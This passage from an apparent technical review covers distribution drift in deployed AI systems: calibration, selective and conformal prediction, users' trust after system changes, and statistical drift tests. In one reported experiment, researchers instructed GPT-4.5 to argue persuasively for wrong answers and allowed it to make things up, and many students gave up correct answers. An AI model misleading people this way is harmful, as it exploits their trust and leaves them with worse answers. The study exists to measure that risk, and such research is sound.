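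Pretraining on the right subject matter does not guarantee good calibration under drift, however. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders (the part of a model that turns a picture into numbers) on satellite and aerial images with simulated cloud and other degradation. On two datasets where all the encoders received the same colour images, those pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery had almost the same ECE in clear conditions as those pretrained on everyday photographs, 0.023 and 0.024 respectively. Under moderately heavy cloud, ECE rose to 0.44 for the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery and 0.25 for the others. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could counteract the decline in calibration. A different kind of classifier roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Operators therefore learn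 little about a model's calibration in bad weather from its calibration on clean test data.

### Confidence from language models

An operator can get a confidence figure from a language model in two ways. The first is to calculate a score from the probabilities the model computes for each token (a word or part of a word) as it writes its answer. The second is to ask the model to state how sure it is as a number, which researchers call verbalized confidence. This works even when the provider hides the token probabilities.

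Models' stated confidence is often poorly calibrated even before drift. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) graded 15 frontier models using Brier scores and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random with calibrated confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. If drift lowers an overconfident model's accuracy but not its stated confidence, the gap between the two widens.

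Tests under shift show that recalibration carries over only in part:

- *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated models on some languages and tested them on others. Token probabilities had an ECE of 0.14, and the paper's own method brought it down to 0.08. But a variant of the method that relied on token probabilities, and did well on familiar data, did worse than the raw probabilities when the shift was between mathematics tasks.
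- *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) examined a model that developers had tuned on human preferences. Under shift, it was overconfident wherever it gave medium or high probabilities, and temperature scaling removed only part of the excess. A training method that the paper proposes did much better.
- *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to give a confidence both before and after reasoning. This improved calibration on science and general-knowledge questions as well, but some miscalibration remained.

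A change of language or subject is probably larger than the month-to-month change in most assistants' inputs, so these results are better evidence that calibration fails to transfer than of how fast it worsens after deployment.

### Systems that answer only when confident

Many systems act on their own only when confidence passes a threshold, and hand the rest of the cases to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction, and the share of cases the system handles itself is its coverage. A model that is right 80% of the time could in principle make no mistakes at 80% coverage, by abstaining on every case it would get wrong. How close it comes depends on how consistently it gives higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones.

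Lowering every confidence score by the same rule can make the scores match the model's actual accuracy without changing how they rank the cases. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) found that temperature scaling consistently reduced expected calibration error (ECE) but left the gap from the ideal system largely unchanged. Ensembles reduced the gap more, because averaging several networks changes the ranking.

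Drift disrupts how a model's confidence scores rank its answers, as well as the scores themselves. Rabanser and Papernot applied increasing distortion to CIFAR-10 images, and also tested a cancer detector on Camelyon17 slides from an unfamiliar hospital. As the distortion increased, selective accuracy (accuracy on the inputs a model chooses to answer) fell further below the ideal. Wrong answers were mixed in with the confident ones, and they conclude that abstention "no longer isolates easy inputs." Lehmann and colleagues report an extreme case in which, under the heaviest simulated cloud, the models' confidence was still high enough for them to answer nearly every image, but only 15% of the answers were right.

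*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures what it takes to get such a system back to its target. Its models sort requests to a virtual assistant by what the user wants. Some requests are out of scope: they fit none of the categories, and the system should leave them unanswered. Before deployment, a statistical test on labelled cases sets the thresholds so that precision, the share of answered requests that the system gets right, meets a target (90% by default in the study).

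One experiment created a label shift by raising the share of out-of-scope requests from about 6% in the original data to 30%.

| Policy at 30% out-of-scope requests | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Old thresholds | 0.753 | not given |
| Reweighting with the exact new shares | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| Reweighting with estimated shares | 0.867 | 0.687 |

Reweighting means resampling the old labelled cases to match the new mix, then choosing the thresholds again. It worked when Priye and colleagues supplied the exact shares of the new mix, but the system then answered fewer than half of all requests. An operator would usually have to estimate the shares, and precision stayed below 90% with estimated shares. At least 30% of the requests were ones the system should have declined anyway, so the low coverage is only partly a flaw in the repair.

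They also simulated a form of concept drift by turning a fraction of the confident correct answers into errors. Reweighting by how common each kind of request has become cannot help in this case, because the requests have not changed. When 5% of those answers became errors, new labels brought precision back to 0.913, at a coverage of 0.517. At 10%, no threshold passed the test in any run, so the system answered nothing.

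As drift raises the error rate, the test becomes hard to pass well before the system misses its target. Priye and colleagues calculate how many labelled, answered cases it takes to certify 90% precision for 50 groups of requests at once, with an 80% chance of success in each. If the true error rate is 5%, each group needs 450 cases. If drift pushes the rate to 9%, still within the 10% the target allows, each group needs 13,407.

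Monitoring also rarely caught the problem in time. The monitor obtained labels for 5% of traffic and ran checks at 40 points. It detected a 2.5% drift of this kind within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. An increase of that size adds few errors to a small labelled sample, and a monitor that checks many times needs a strict threshold at each check to avoid false alarms.

### Conformal prediction

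Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the right answer at least, say, 90% of the time. In this literature, "coverage" means how often it does.

The method needs labelled cases that the model did not train on. Suppose the developer has 99. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, and the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new case, the method scores each possible answer the same way and returns the set of answers that score at or below the threshold. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right answer. A poor model still meets this guarantee, but its sets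 are larger.

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers for each case, and can be calibrated so that the sets miss the right answer at most 10% of the time. The method assumes that the model's error on a new case is equally likely to fall at any rank among its errors on past cases, which holds if the cases are what statisticians call exchangeable. Drift breaks this assumption. If new cases are harder for the model, their errors rank near the top more often, and the sets miss the right answer more than 10% of the time.

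Weighted versions restore the guarantee for some shifts by weighting labelled cases more heavily when they resemble the new ones. The weights depend on how the mix of cases has changed, and if that change is estimated, coverage is only approximate. Weighted versions don't correct for concept drift, because the old labels no longer apply. Adaptive versions move the threshold as outcomes arrive. A miss makes the next sets larger and a hit makes them slightly smaller, so the share of misses settles near 10% over a long run, however the data change. This requires labels that arrive promptly, and misses can still cluster just after a change.

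Even where the guarantee holds, it is an average over all cases. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this average can hide. The researchers applied a model that predicts death within two years to 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom died. These patients came from a population with a lower death rate than the one the model was trained on. The system released a patient without human review if the prediction set contained only "survives." At first it sent everyone to review. The researchers then used some of the new patients to correct the log-odds by a constant, as described above, and others to set the conformal threshold.

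Coverage fell only slightly, from 91.7% to 91.0%, and the share of patients needing review fell to 42.5%. But the sets included death for only 61% of the patients who died, down from 100%, and the system released the other 39% without review. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows the sets to miss the true outcome for 10% of all patients. When 22.8% of patients die, all of those misses can occur among them, so coverage among them can be as low as 1 − 0.10/0.228, or about 56%.

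The numbers come from repeated splits of one small group of patients, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Both before and after the correction, a second model, which used features of the patients' scans, released about 41% of the patients who died. Setting a separate threshold for deaths cut the first model's figure to 1.7%, but sent 95.6% of patients to review. The developer needs at least nine deaths among the calibration patients to set such a threshold at the 90% level, but a typical split had seven.

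## How users' trust falls out of step with a changed system

People learn how far to trust a system from its past answers, so when the system changes, their trust is out of date. If they don't notice that it has become worse, they keep accepting answers that are no longer good enough. If they do notice, often because of a few glaring mistakes, they may trust the system too little, even after the operator has fixed it.

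In 2004 John Lee and Katrina See argued that trust in automation should match what the automation can do. The results of a mismatch are usually called misuse and disuse, terms that come from a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. Li, Yang and colleagues explain in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) that too much trust leads to misuse, which means relying on a system where it is unreliable. Too little leads to disuse, which means rejecting its advice even where that advice is better than one's own judgement. In the tax example, an employee who still accepts every answer after the rule change is misusing the assistant. If she then catches one bad mistake and goes back to working everything out by hand, she loses the benefit of the 85% of answers that are still right.

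### When nobody says which answers were wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to a language model that gives bad advice in conversation. Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer, and the researchers counted how many students gave in.

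They ran the test with and without feedback (telling students the correct answer after each conversation). In the first two experiments (123 and 128 students), the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about. In the third (420 students), it was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. About half of the students in the third experiment received a one-line hint instead of a conversation.

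| Fifth question | Feedback | Gave in after four right answers | Gave in after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student sure and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student sure and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Students became much warier of the bad adviser when they got feedback. Without it, they followed good and bad advisers about equally (the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance). Their trust started high, and they lost it only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Jones and colleagues had expected trust to start low and grow with a good record.

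The 67% in the table comes from the case most like drift, in which an adviser with a perfect record makes its first mistake. That share of students dropped a correct answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% of students who had met the same adviser but never learned how good its record was. A good record that people have been able to verify may therefore make them more vulnerable when the system changes.

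In the second experiment, students who received no feedback rated the bad adviser as wrong more often than the good one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally. A survey might therefore detect doubts that don't affect how much users rely on a system.

The experiment differs from drift in two ways. The researchers instructed the model to persuade and allowed it to make things up, so its errors were probably harder to resist than those of an ordinary assistant. But the bad adviser was wrong all four times, so participants had far more errors to notice than employees using the tax assistant, whose error rate for them rises from 5% to 15%.

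### Judging a system by whether it agrees with you

People who can't check a system's answers tend to compare them with their own opinions. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, had 301 online workers predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. The workers made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer. The first 20 were cases where most people feel sure of their judgement, though they are not always right. Lu and Yin designed three models that agreed with the majority view on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, but were each right exactly 70% of the time.

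The workers received no feedback. All three models gave identical predictions on ten further cases where people tend to be unsure. Workers who had met the most agreeable model followed its advice more than those who had met the least agreeable one, whether the advice was right or wrong. They also thought the model was more accurate.

This habit could be especially harmful under concept drift. After the tax rule changes, an assistant that still gives last year's answer agrees with what most employees remember, while an updated assistant contradicts it. Users who judge by agreement would then trust the outdated one.

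Lu and Yin repeated the experiment with 466 other workers, this time telling them the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, which was either 50% or 80%. Earlier agreement no longer had a significant effect on reliance, while the accuracy figure did. A stated accuracy figure can therefore replace a misleading impression, provided it is current. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, found that people's trust depends on both the accuracy they are told and the accuracy they observe, and that what they observe can change how much the stated figure matters. But users who never see outcomes cannot check the stated figure against their own experience. If the tax assistant's website still advertises its launch accuracy of 90% after the rule change has cut overall accuracy to 82%, the old figure will probably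 keep trust too high.

### Telling people that the confidence scores are wrong

Many systems show a confidence score with each answer so that people know when to check. Drift can make these scores wrong, and Li and colleagues tested whether people notice. In their first experiment, 126 people guessed whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw an AI's guess and its confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

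After ten practice photographs without feedback, only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised it as such. Most thought the confidence scores were about right. Over the next 30 photographs, the well-calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, the overconfident one by 7.2 and the underconfident one by 6.5. A ten-point error in the scores therefore removed around 40% of the AI's benefit, although its answers were no less accurate.

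In the second experiment, another 126 people were told during practice whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They were also given the correct answers and the AI's overall accuracy. About three quarters now recognised the problem. With the overconfident AI, the misuse rate fell from 41% to 32%, but the disuse rate rose from 73% to 80%. The overall benefit was 8.0 points, not significantly different from 7.2.

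People had stopped trusting the AI's answers as well as its scores. This may be partly because the message illustrated overconfidence with an AI that is right 70% of the time when its score is 90%, a gap twice as large as the real one. The message also didn't tell people how to adjust the scores. An instruction to read 80% as 70% might have worked better than a general warning, but the study did not test that.

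### Five confident mistakes

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied what happens when people do notice a failure. Participants played a 60-question betting game. For each question, they saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence score, judged whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on that judgement. They learned the result immediately. The questions had invented premises, so nobody could look up the answers and the confidence score was the main clue.

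One group, the control, saw an AI that was right 70% of the time and was usually more confident when it was right. A second group saw the same kind of AI for ten questions, then five wrong answers given with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more ordinary questions. The control group bet 7 cents on average and judged 89% of answers correctly, while the second group bet 5 cents and judged 78% correctly.

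The lasting harm looks milder when the results are broken down by stage. After question 40, people who had seen the five mistakes judged 90% of answers correctly, almost the same as the control group's 92%. They had relearned how to read the scores, but they still bet only 5.3 cents, compared with the control group's 6.8. After the mistakes they earned about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the control group, and by the end of the game most of that loss came from cautious bets rather than bad judgement.

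The bets measure how confident participants were in their own judgment of the AI, which is narrower than trust in the AI. Participants could bet that an answer was wrong, so a small bet means they doubted their judgment, whether it was for or against the AI. This still matters to an operator, because people who can't tell good answers from bad ones have to check all of them.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident mistakes. A single mistake had no clear effect on bets. Beyond five, bets stopped falling, but people's judgement got worse. Those who saw nine mistakes correctly judged 72% of answers up to question 40 and earned 118 cents over the rest of the game, while people who saw none earned 207. It is reasonable to stop believing high scores after nine confident mistakes, but that distrust was misplaced once the scores were reliable again. Users may be left with the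 same misplaced distrust if an operator repairs a system without telling them.

Correct answers given with low confidence reduced bets less than confident mistakes did, but they cut earnings nearly as much, to 4.2 cents per question.

Distrust also spread from one subject to another. In a version of the game with both trivia and mathematics questions, the confident mistakes all came from one subject. Bets fell by 0.9 cents on that subject and by 0.5 cents on the other. A tax assistant that fails on one deduction could therefore lose some of its users' trust on other topics.

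Trust recovered slowly relative to the length of the game, but the average game lasted under seven minutes, and the 45 questions after the mistakes took about five minutes. The experiment shows that distrust can outlast its cause by dozens of questions, but not whether it lasts until the next day. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might soften people's feelings, whether positive or negative.

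### Updates that improve the model and hurt the team

An update can leave users' trust misplaced even when it makes a system more accurate, because people learn where a system fails as well as how often. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned over a year to trust a system's predictions about elderly patients. The developer then replaces the system with a version that is more accurate overall but makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

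They tested this with a game in which online workers judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and passing the object to a perfect solver earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its advice also earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Workers saw the result of every choice, and they could make money only by learning where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

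After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Teams did better when the remaining errors were a subset of the old ones. When the update introduced new kinds of errors, teams did worse than those whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because workers had to learn again where it made mistakes.

With these pay-offs, the effect can be large. Suppose a worker knows exactly which 20 of 100 objects Marvin gets wrong. She accepts its advice on the other 80 and earns $3.20. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. If the 15 remaining errors are all among the original 20, she still earns $3.20 without changing anything, and she can earn $3.40 once she learns which five objects Marvin now gets right. If all 15 errors are new and she keeps her old habits, she accepts 65 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, so her earnings fall to $2.60 − $2.40 = $0.20 per 100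 objects until she works out what has changed.

Bansal and colleagues measure this with a **compatibility score**:

C = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

A score of 1 means the new version makes no new errors. In the bad update above, the old version was right on 80 objects and the new one is still right on 65 of them, so C is 65/80, or about 0.81. The accuracy figures, 80% and 85%, don't show the problem.

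Ordinary retraining can produce low compatibility scores. Bansal and colleagues trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Every retrained model ranked cases better than its predecessor, but compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At 0.40, the new model was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. Most operators don't retrain on 25 times as much data, so their scores may well be higher, but they have to calculate them to find out.

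A developer can also train for compatibility. Training normally minimises a loss L, which is large when a model gives the right answer a low probability. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

L_c = L + λ × D

D is the same loss, counted only on cases that the old model got right, so the new model is penalized more for errors on those cases. The developer chooses λ, the weight of this penalty. In the paper's tests, a moderate weight made updates noticeably more compatible and reduced accuracy only slightly, but very high compatibility reduced accuracy more.

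Under concept drift, developers have to use today's rules to decide which answers are right, both in the score and in the penalty. If a developer calculates D with last year's labels, the penalty rewards the new model for repeating last year's answers. Even a perfect score doesn't rule out errors that both versions share, including those that the rule change has just created.

### Whether people can tell that an update made things worse

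People often assume that an update is an improvement. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, cite earlier research in which users kept trusting a model after an update made it perform worse. In their own experiment, participants coached a software agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the agent switched to a new way of playing. The researchers had told participants in advance that the new way could be better or worse.

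Some participants received only a notice that the agent had changed. Others saw the old and new versions play side by side, on the same board as before, on a random board, or on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. Demonstrations on the board with the largest difference worked best, and they helped most when the new version was worse. They also counteracted people's tendency to assume their own corrections had helped.

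However, the researchers needed to know how each version scored on every board to pick that one. An operator can do something similar for an update by replaying old cases through both versions and showing users where the answers differ most. When drift comes from outside, as with the new tax rule, there is no second version to compare, and the operator may not know that anything has changed.

### Warning users about individual cases

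Under covariate shift, operators can also tell users when an input is unusual, because software can often detect this before anyone knows whether the AI's answer is right. *Warnings and Endorsements* tested whether telling users helps. Participants adjusted an AI's numerical predictions, some for cases like its training data and some for cases outside that range. The AI was less reliable on the unfamiliar cases, so participants should have corrected those more, but they corrected both kinds by similar amounts. Their answers deviated from the best possible prediction by 143% to 176% more than those of people who saw only one kind of case.

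In a second experiment, a warning on unfamiliar cases cut people's deviation from the best prediction by 35%, an endorsement on familiar cases cut it by 28%, and both together cut it by 49%. But if mixing familiar and unfamiliar cases had increased the deviation as much here as in the first experiment, people who saw both messages would still have deviated 24% to 41% more than people who saw only one kind of case. In a third experiment, the messages also helped with borderline cases, just outside the training range.

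Without such messages, people's ability to spot unfamiliar cases seems to depend on the task. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend, with help from an AI. Participants agreed with the AI less often when the defendants differed from those in its training data, and in particular they accepted fewer of its wrong predictions. But when they guessed someone's profession from a short biography, they agreed with the AI more often on unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues had expected people to have better intuitions about professions than about reoffending, so knowing a subject well is apparently not enough to recognize cases that differ from the training data.

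A message can also be more specific than "unusual case", for example by giving the AI's accuracy on similar cases. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 people predicted whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year, with advice from an AI. One group saw how accurate the AI had been for similar individuals, along with its overall accuracy of 80%. This helped them judge when to follow the AI, and it helped slightly more than a confidence score did.

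Warnings and endorsements both rely on old data, so neither reflects a change in the right answers. After the tax rule changes, employees' questions still look familiar, and the assistant's recorded accuracy on similar questions is still 95%. A system that endorsed familiar cases would encourage people to trust the answers that had become wrong. Warnings are therefore safer than endorsements wherever the right answers can change, even though the two together did best in the experiment.

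The evidence is less settled for language models. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reviews studies that highlighted doubtful passages or added phrases such as "I'm not sure", and reports that only some of these methods helped people rely on the model appropriately. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tests an assistant that changed its behaviour according to how much the user trusted it at that moment. This reduced overreliance when trust was high and underreliance when it was low. However, it required knowing the user's trust level after every exchange, and simple rules for guessing that level from past behaviour worked poorly.

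### From games to work where errors surface late

Most participants in these experiments were students or online workers doing unfamiliar tasks for small stakes. Professionals know more about their tasks and have more to lose. Li and colleagues expect people to be more cautious in fields such as medicine, which could mean less misuse and more disuse than in a photograph quiz, but their experiment didn't measure this difference.

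The timing of feedback probably matters more. In the betting game and in Marvin's factory, people learned the outcome within seconds. Jones and colleagues list reasons this seldom happens with real advice: people mostly ask about things they don't know, the results of financial or career advice arrive late and have many other causes, and some questions never get a definite answer. Lu and Yin add that a decision can prevent people from learning whether it was right. A college, for example, never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done.

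Slow feedback should make overtrust last longer. If anything, the laboratory results underestimate how long it lasts in practice, since the people who adjusted to a bad adviser did so because someone told them the right answers.

The effect on distrust is harder to predict. Players of the betting game saw whether the AI was right on every question, however little they bet. An accountant who has stopped using the tax assistant doesn't see the good answers it would have given after the repair, so she has no reason to trust it again. But she may never have found out about the original mistakes, or may have half forgotten them by her next question. The experiments are better evidence that confident mistakes can cause lasting distrust than of how long that distrust lasts at work.

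The sizes of the effects can't be compared across studies either, because one measures cents, another counts changed answers and a third counts agreement. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) notes that researchers still have no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance over repeated use. An operator would need such a measure to track appropriate reliance alongside accuracy.

### Users as drift detectors

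One argument for relying on users to detect drift is that they see real inputs and know the context, and some find out what happened afterwards. Nurses at Michigan complained about the sepsis alerts within weeks of the first COVID-19 patient, and programmers complained about Claude Code while Anthropic's tests still failed to reproduce the faults.

Jones and colleagues' results give this idea some support. In students' first conversations, before the adviser had a track record, they looked at questions on which the students felt sure of their answers. The adviser won 84% of these disagreements when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. The difference disappeared on questions where the students felt unsure. Users are therefore more likely to catch errors in subjects they know, where they least need to ask for help.

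Any one user also sees few answers, so her impression that the system has got worse is weak evidence. An employee who asks the tax assistant 20 questions a year and checks every answer should expect one error a year before the rule change and three after it. But she has an 8% chance of seeing three or more errors in a year even if nothing has changed, and a 40% chance of seeing fewer than three if the rule has changed.

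Pooling users' reports makes a drop in accuracy much easier to detect. If 1,000 employees each ask 20 questions a year and the error rate rises from 5% to 15%, wrong answers rise from 1,000 to 3,000 a year. Even if only one in 50 leads to a complaint, complaints rise from 20 to 60 a year, and someone counting them would notice within a few months.

The calculation works only if people complain about wrong answers at a constant rate, and the experiments give reasons to doubt that they do. People who trust the assistant too much don't check its answers, so they have nothing to report. People who judge an answer by whether they agree with it will complain about the new, correct answer and accept the old one. Complaints can also rise because the service has more users or because a news story has made users suspicious.

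Asking users to recheck a few randomly chosen answers against an official source would avoid most of these biases, since which answers get checked would no longer depend on who felt suspicious. Rechecking takes time, and it works only where an up-to-date source exists.

The supplement to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* recommends that hospitals give frontline staff a way to flag suspected shifts, so that the committee responsible for the hospital's AI can review them formally. This is a sensible use of complaints, since a cluster of them is a good reason to grade some recent answers. But a month without complaints is poor evidence that the system still works, because users don't report errors they haven't noticed.

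## Comparing recent inputs with a reference sample

An operator who has no labels yet can still check whether recent inputs resemble those from the reference period. Banks have done this for decades, because loans take time to default. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that a bank expecting 5 of 100 new customers to default within a year must wait a year to find out whether it was right. Until then, it can check whether the new customers resemble those whose records it used to build its model.

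### How a batch test works

Most tools follow some version of the steps in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of drift detection:

1. The operator chooses a reference sample and a recent window, such as 5,000 questions from the launch month and 1,000 from last week.
2. Software reduces each input to numbers. For a loan application, these may simply be income and age. For an image or a text, they usually come from a neural network.
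3. It computes a distance between the two sets of numbers.
4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm.

Two samples from the same source rarely match exactly, so the threshold for detecting drift has to allow for chance differences. A permutation test can set this threshold. The software pools the two samples, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, measures the distance between the groups, and repeats this many times. If the distance between the original samples is larger than 95% of the shuffled distances, it is significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a distance that large no more than about one time in twenty.

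### Four ways to measure the difference

The **population stability index** (PSI) sorts inputs into bins, such as income bands, and compares the share of inputs in each:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

A bin adds a positive amount whenever its share changes, in either direction. In the tax example there are two bins, and case 1 moves the mix from 80/20 to 40/60:

- Group A adds (0.40 − 0.80) × ln(0.40 / 0.80) = 0.277.
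- Group B adds (0.60 − 0.20) × ln(0.60 / 0.20) = 0.439.

The total is about 0.72, above the usual alarm threshold of 0.25. In case 2, where the tax rule changes, the mix is still 80/20, so both terms are zero and the index is 0.

The **Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic** (KS) compares one numerical feature without using bins:

KS = largest value over all z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

F(z) is the share of inputs at or below z, where z could be the number of words in a question. If 50% of the questions received at launch had at most 20 words, and only 35% of this week's do, the gap at 20 words is 15 percentage points. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest such gap at any length.

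**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) can handle many numbers per input at once. It uses a similarity score k, which is close to 1 for two nearly identical inputs and close to 0 for two very different ones:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If nothing has changed, old inputs resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the terms cancel out apart from noise.

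The **classifier test** trains a model on half of each sample to tell old inputs from new ones, then tests it on the other half. If the test data contains equal numbers of old and new inputs, guessing gives 50% accuracy. With 100 test inputs, the model must classify at least 59 correctly to beat chance at the 5% level.

The table applies all four to the tax assistant, ignoring sampling noise. For KS, group A is 0 and group B is 1. For MMD, two questions have a similarity of 1 if they come from the same group and 0 otherwise.

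| Change from launch | Accuracy (90% at launch) | PSI | KS | MMD² | Best possible classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix becomes 40/60 | 80% | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 70% |
| Mix becomes 60/40 | 85% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 60% |
| Mix becomes 95/5 | 94% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 57.5% |
| Tax rule changes | 82% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

PSI is higher for the move to 95/5, which improves accuracy, than for the move to 60/40, which lowers it by five points. PSI heavily weights relative changes in small bins, and the move to 95/5 shrinks group B to a quarter of its former share. The other three measures happen to rank the two changes the other way round, but none of them measures accuracy.

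### Where the 0.25 line comes from

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the population stability index and its thresholds to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. In an example, Lewis took a value below 0.10 to mean no action was needed, one between 0.10 and 0.25 to call for investigation, and one above 0.25 to signal a change that might require a new model. He didn't derive these thresholds from an error rate, a sample size or an effect on accuracy. Alibaba Cloud's *population stability index* documentation still gives the same two thresholds, while Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* sets the upper one at 0.2.

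A fixed line is a poor fit for small samples. If nothing has changed, the average PSI is roughly

(number of bins − 1) / (number of recent inputs)

With ten bins and 50 inputs, noise alone therefore gives about 0.18. With 1,000 inputs, it gives 0.009. (Minitab's page states that PSI tends to increase with sample size, which is the reverse of what the formula implies.)

Potgieter and colleagues simulated this with ten equal bins. When nothing had changed, the index reached the alarm level of 0.25 in 24% of samples of 50 and in fewer than 1% of samples of 100. A real shift with a true index of 0.1 triggered the alarm in 55% of samples of 50, but almost never in samples of 500. They count the lack of alarms in the larger samples as a failure to detect change. That seems harsh, since a large sample gives a value close to the true 0.1, the level below which Lewis recommends no action. A stronger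 objection to the fixed threshold is that the same shift can lead a small bank to rebuild its model and a large one to ignore it.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 features and no drift. With an alarm threshold of 0.2, PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 records, on 29 days at 100 records, 12 at 150, fewer than 2 at 200, and none at 300 or more.

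Instead of borrowing a threshold, an operator can simulate many samples of the right size from the reference shares and see how high the index goes when nothing has changed, as du Pisanie and colleagues describe. This controls false alarms, but it doesn't show how much change matters.

### The comparison in "Failing Loudly"

Images have no obvious bins, and comparing thousands of pixels one by one works badly. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser et al., 2019) compared methods for extracting numbers from each image and tests to run on those numbers. Much of the later work builds on this comparison.

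The experiments used two sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The researchers altered the test images by adding noise, rotating and shifting them, applying adversarial changes (tiny edits designed to fool a model), removing images of one class, and combining some of these alterations. Most alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. The statistical tests then received between 10 and 10,000 images and used a significance level of 5%.

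The best overall method reused a classifier already trained to name the objects. For each image, it outputs ten probabilities, one per class. The method ran a KS test on each of the ten and raised an alarm if any result was significant at the 0.5% level, a tenth of the usual 5%. Dividing the level by the number of tests, called the Bonferroni correction, keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

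| Share of shifts detected | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier's outputs, KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Compressed images, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier test (old or new?) | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

(The compressed images came from an untrained neural network.)

This result is useful to operators because anyone who runs a classifier already has its outputs. The percentages depend on the mix of shifts the researchers chose, so they are more useful for ranking methods than for predicting how well a method will work elsewhere. Even with 10,000 images, the best method detected weak noise only 10% of the time. It detected the removal of images from one class in 7% of cases with 100 images and in 70% with 10,000.

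The tests also flagged changes that did no harm. MNIST's own training and test images, supposedly a random split, differed significantly, partly because the sixes in one set leaned slightly more to the right. To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that the classifier test most confidently identifies as new, and checking the deployed model's accuracy on them. This takes far fewer labels than labelling every input. But these are the most unusual inputs, so the model's accuracy on them may well be lower than on recent inputs in general.

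### What later comparisons changed

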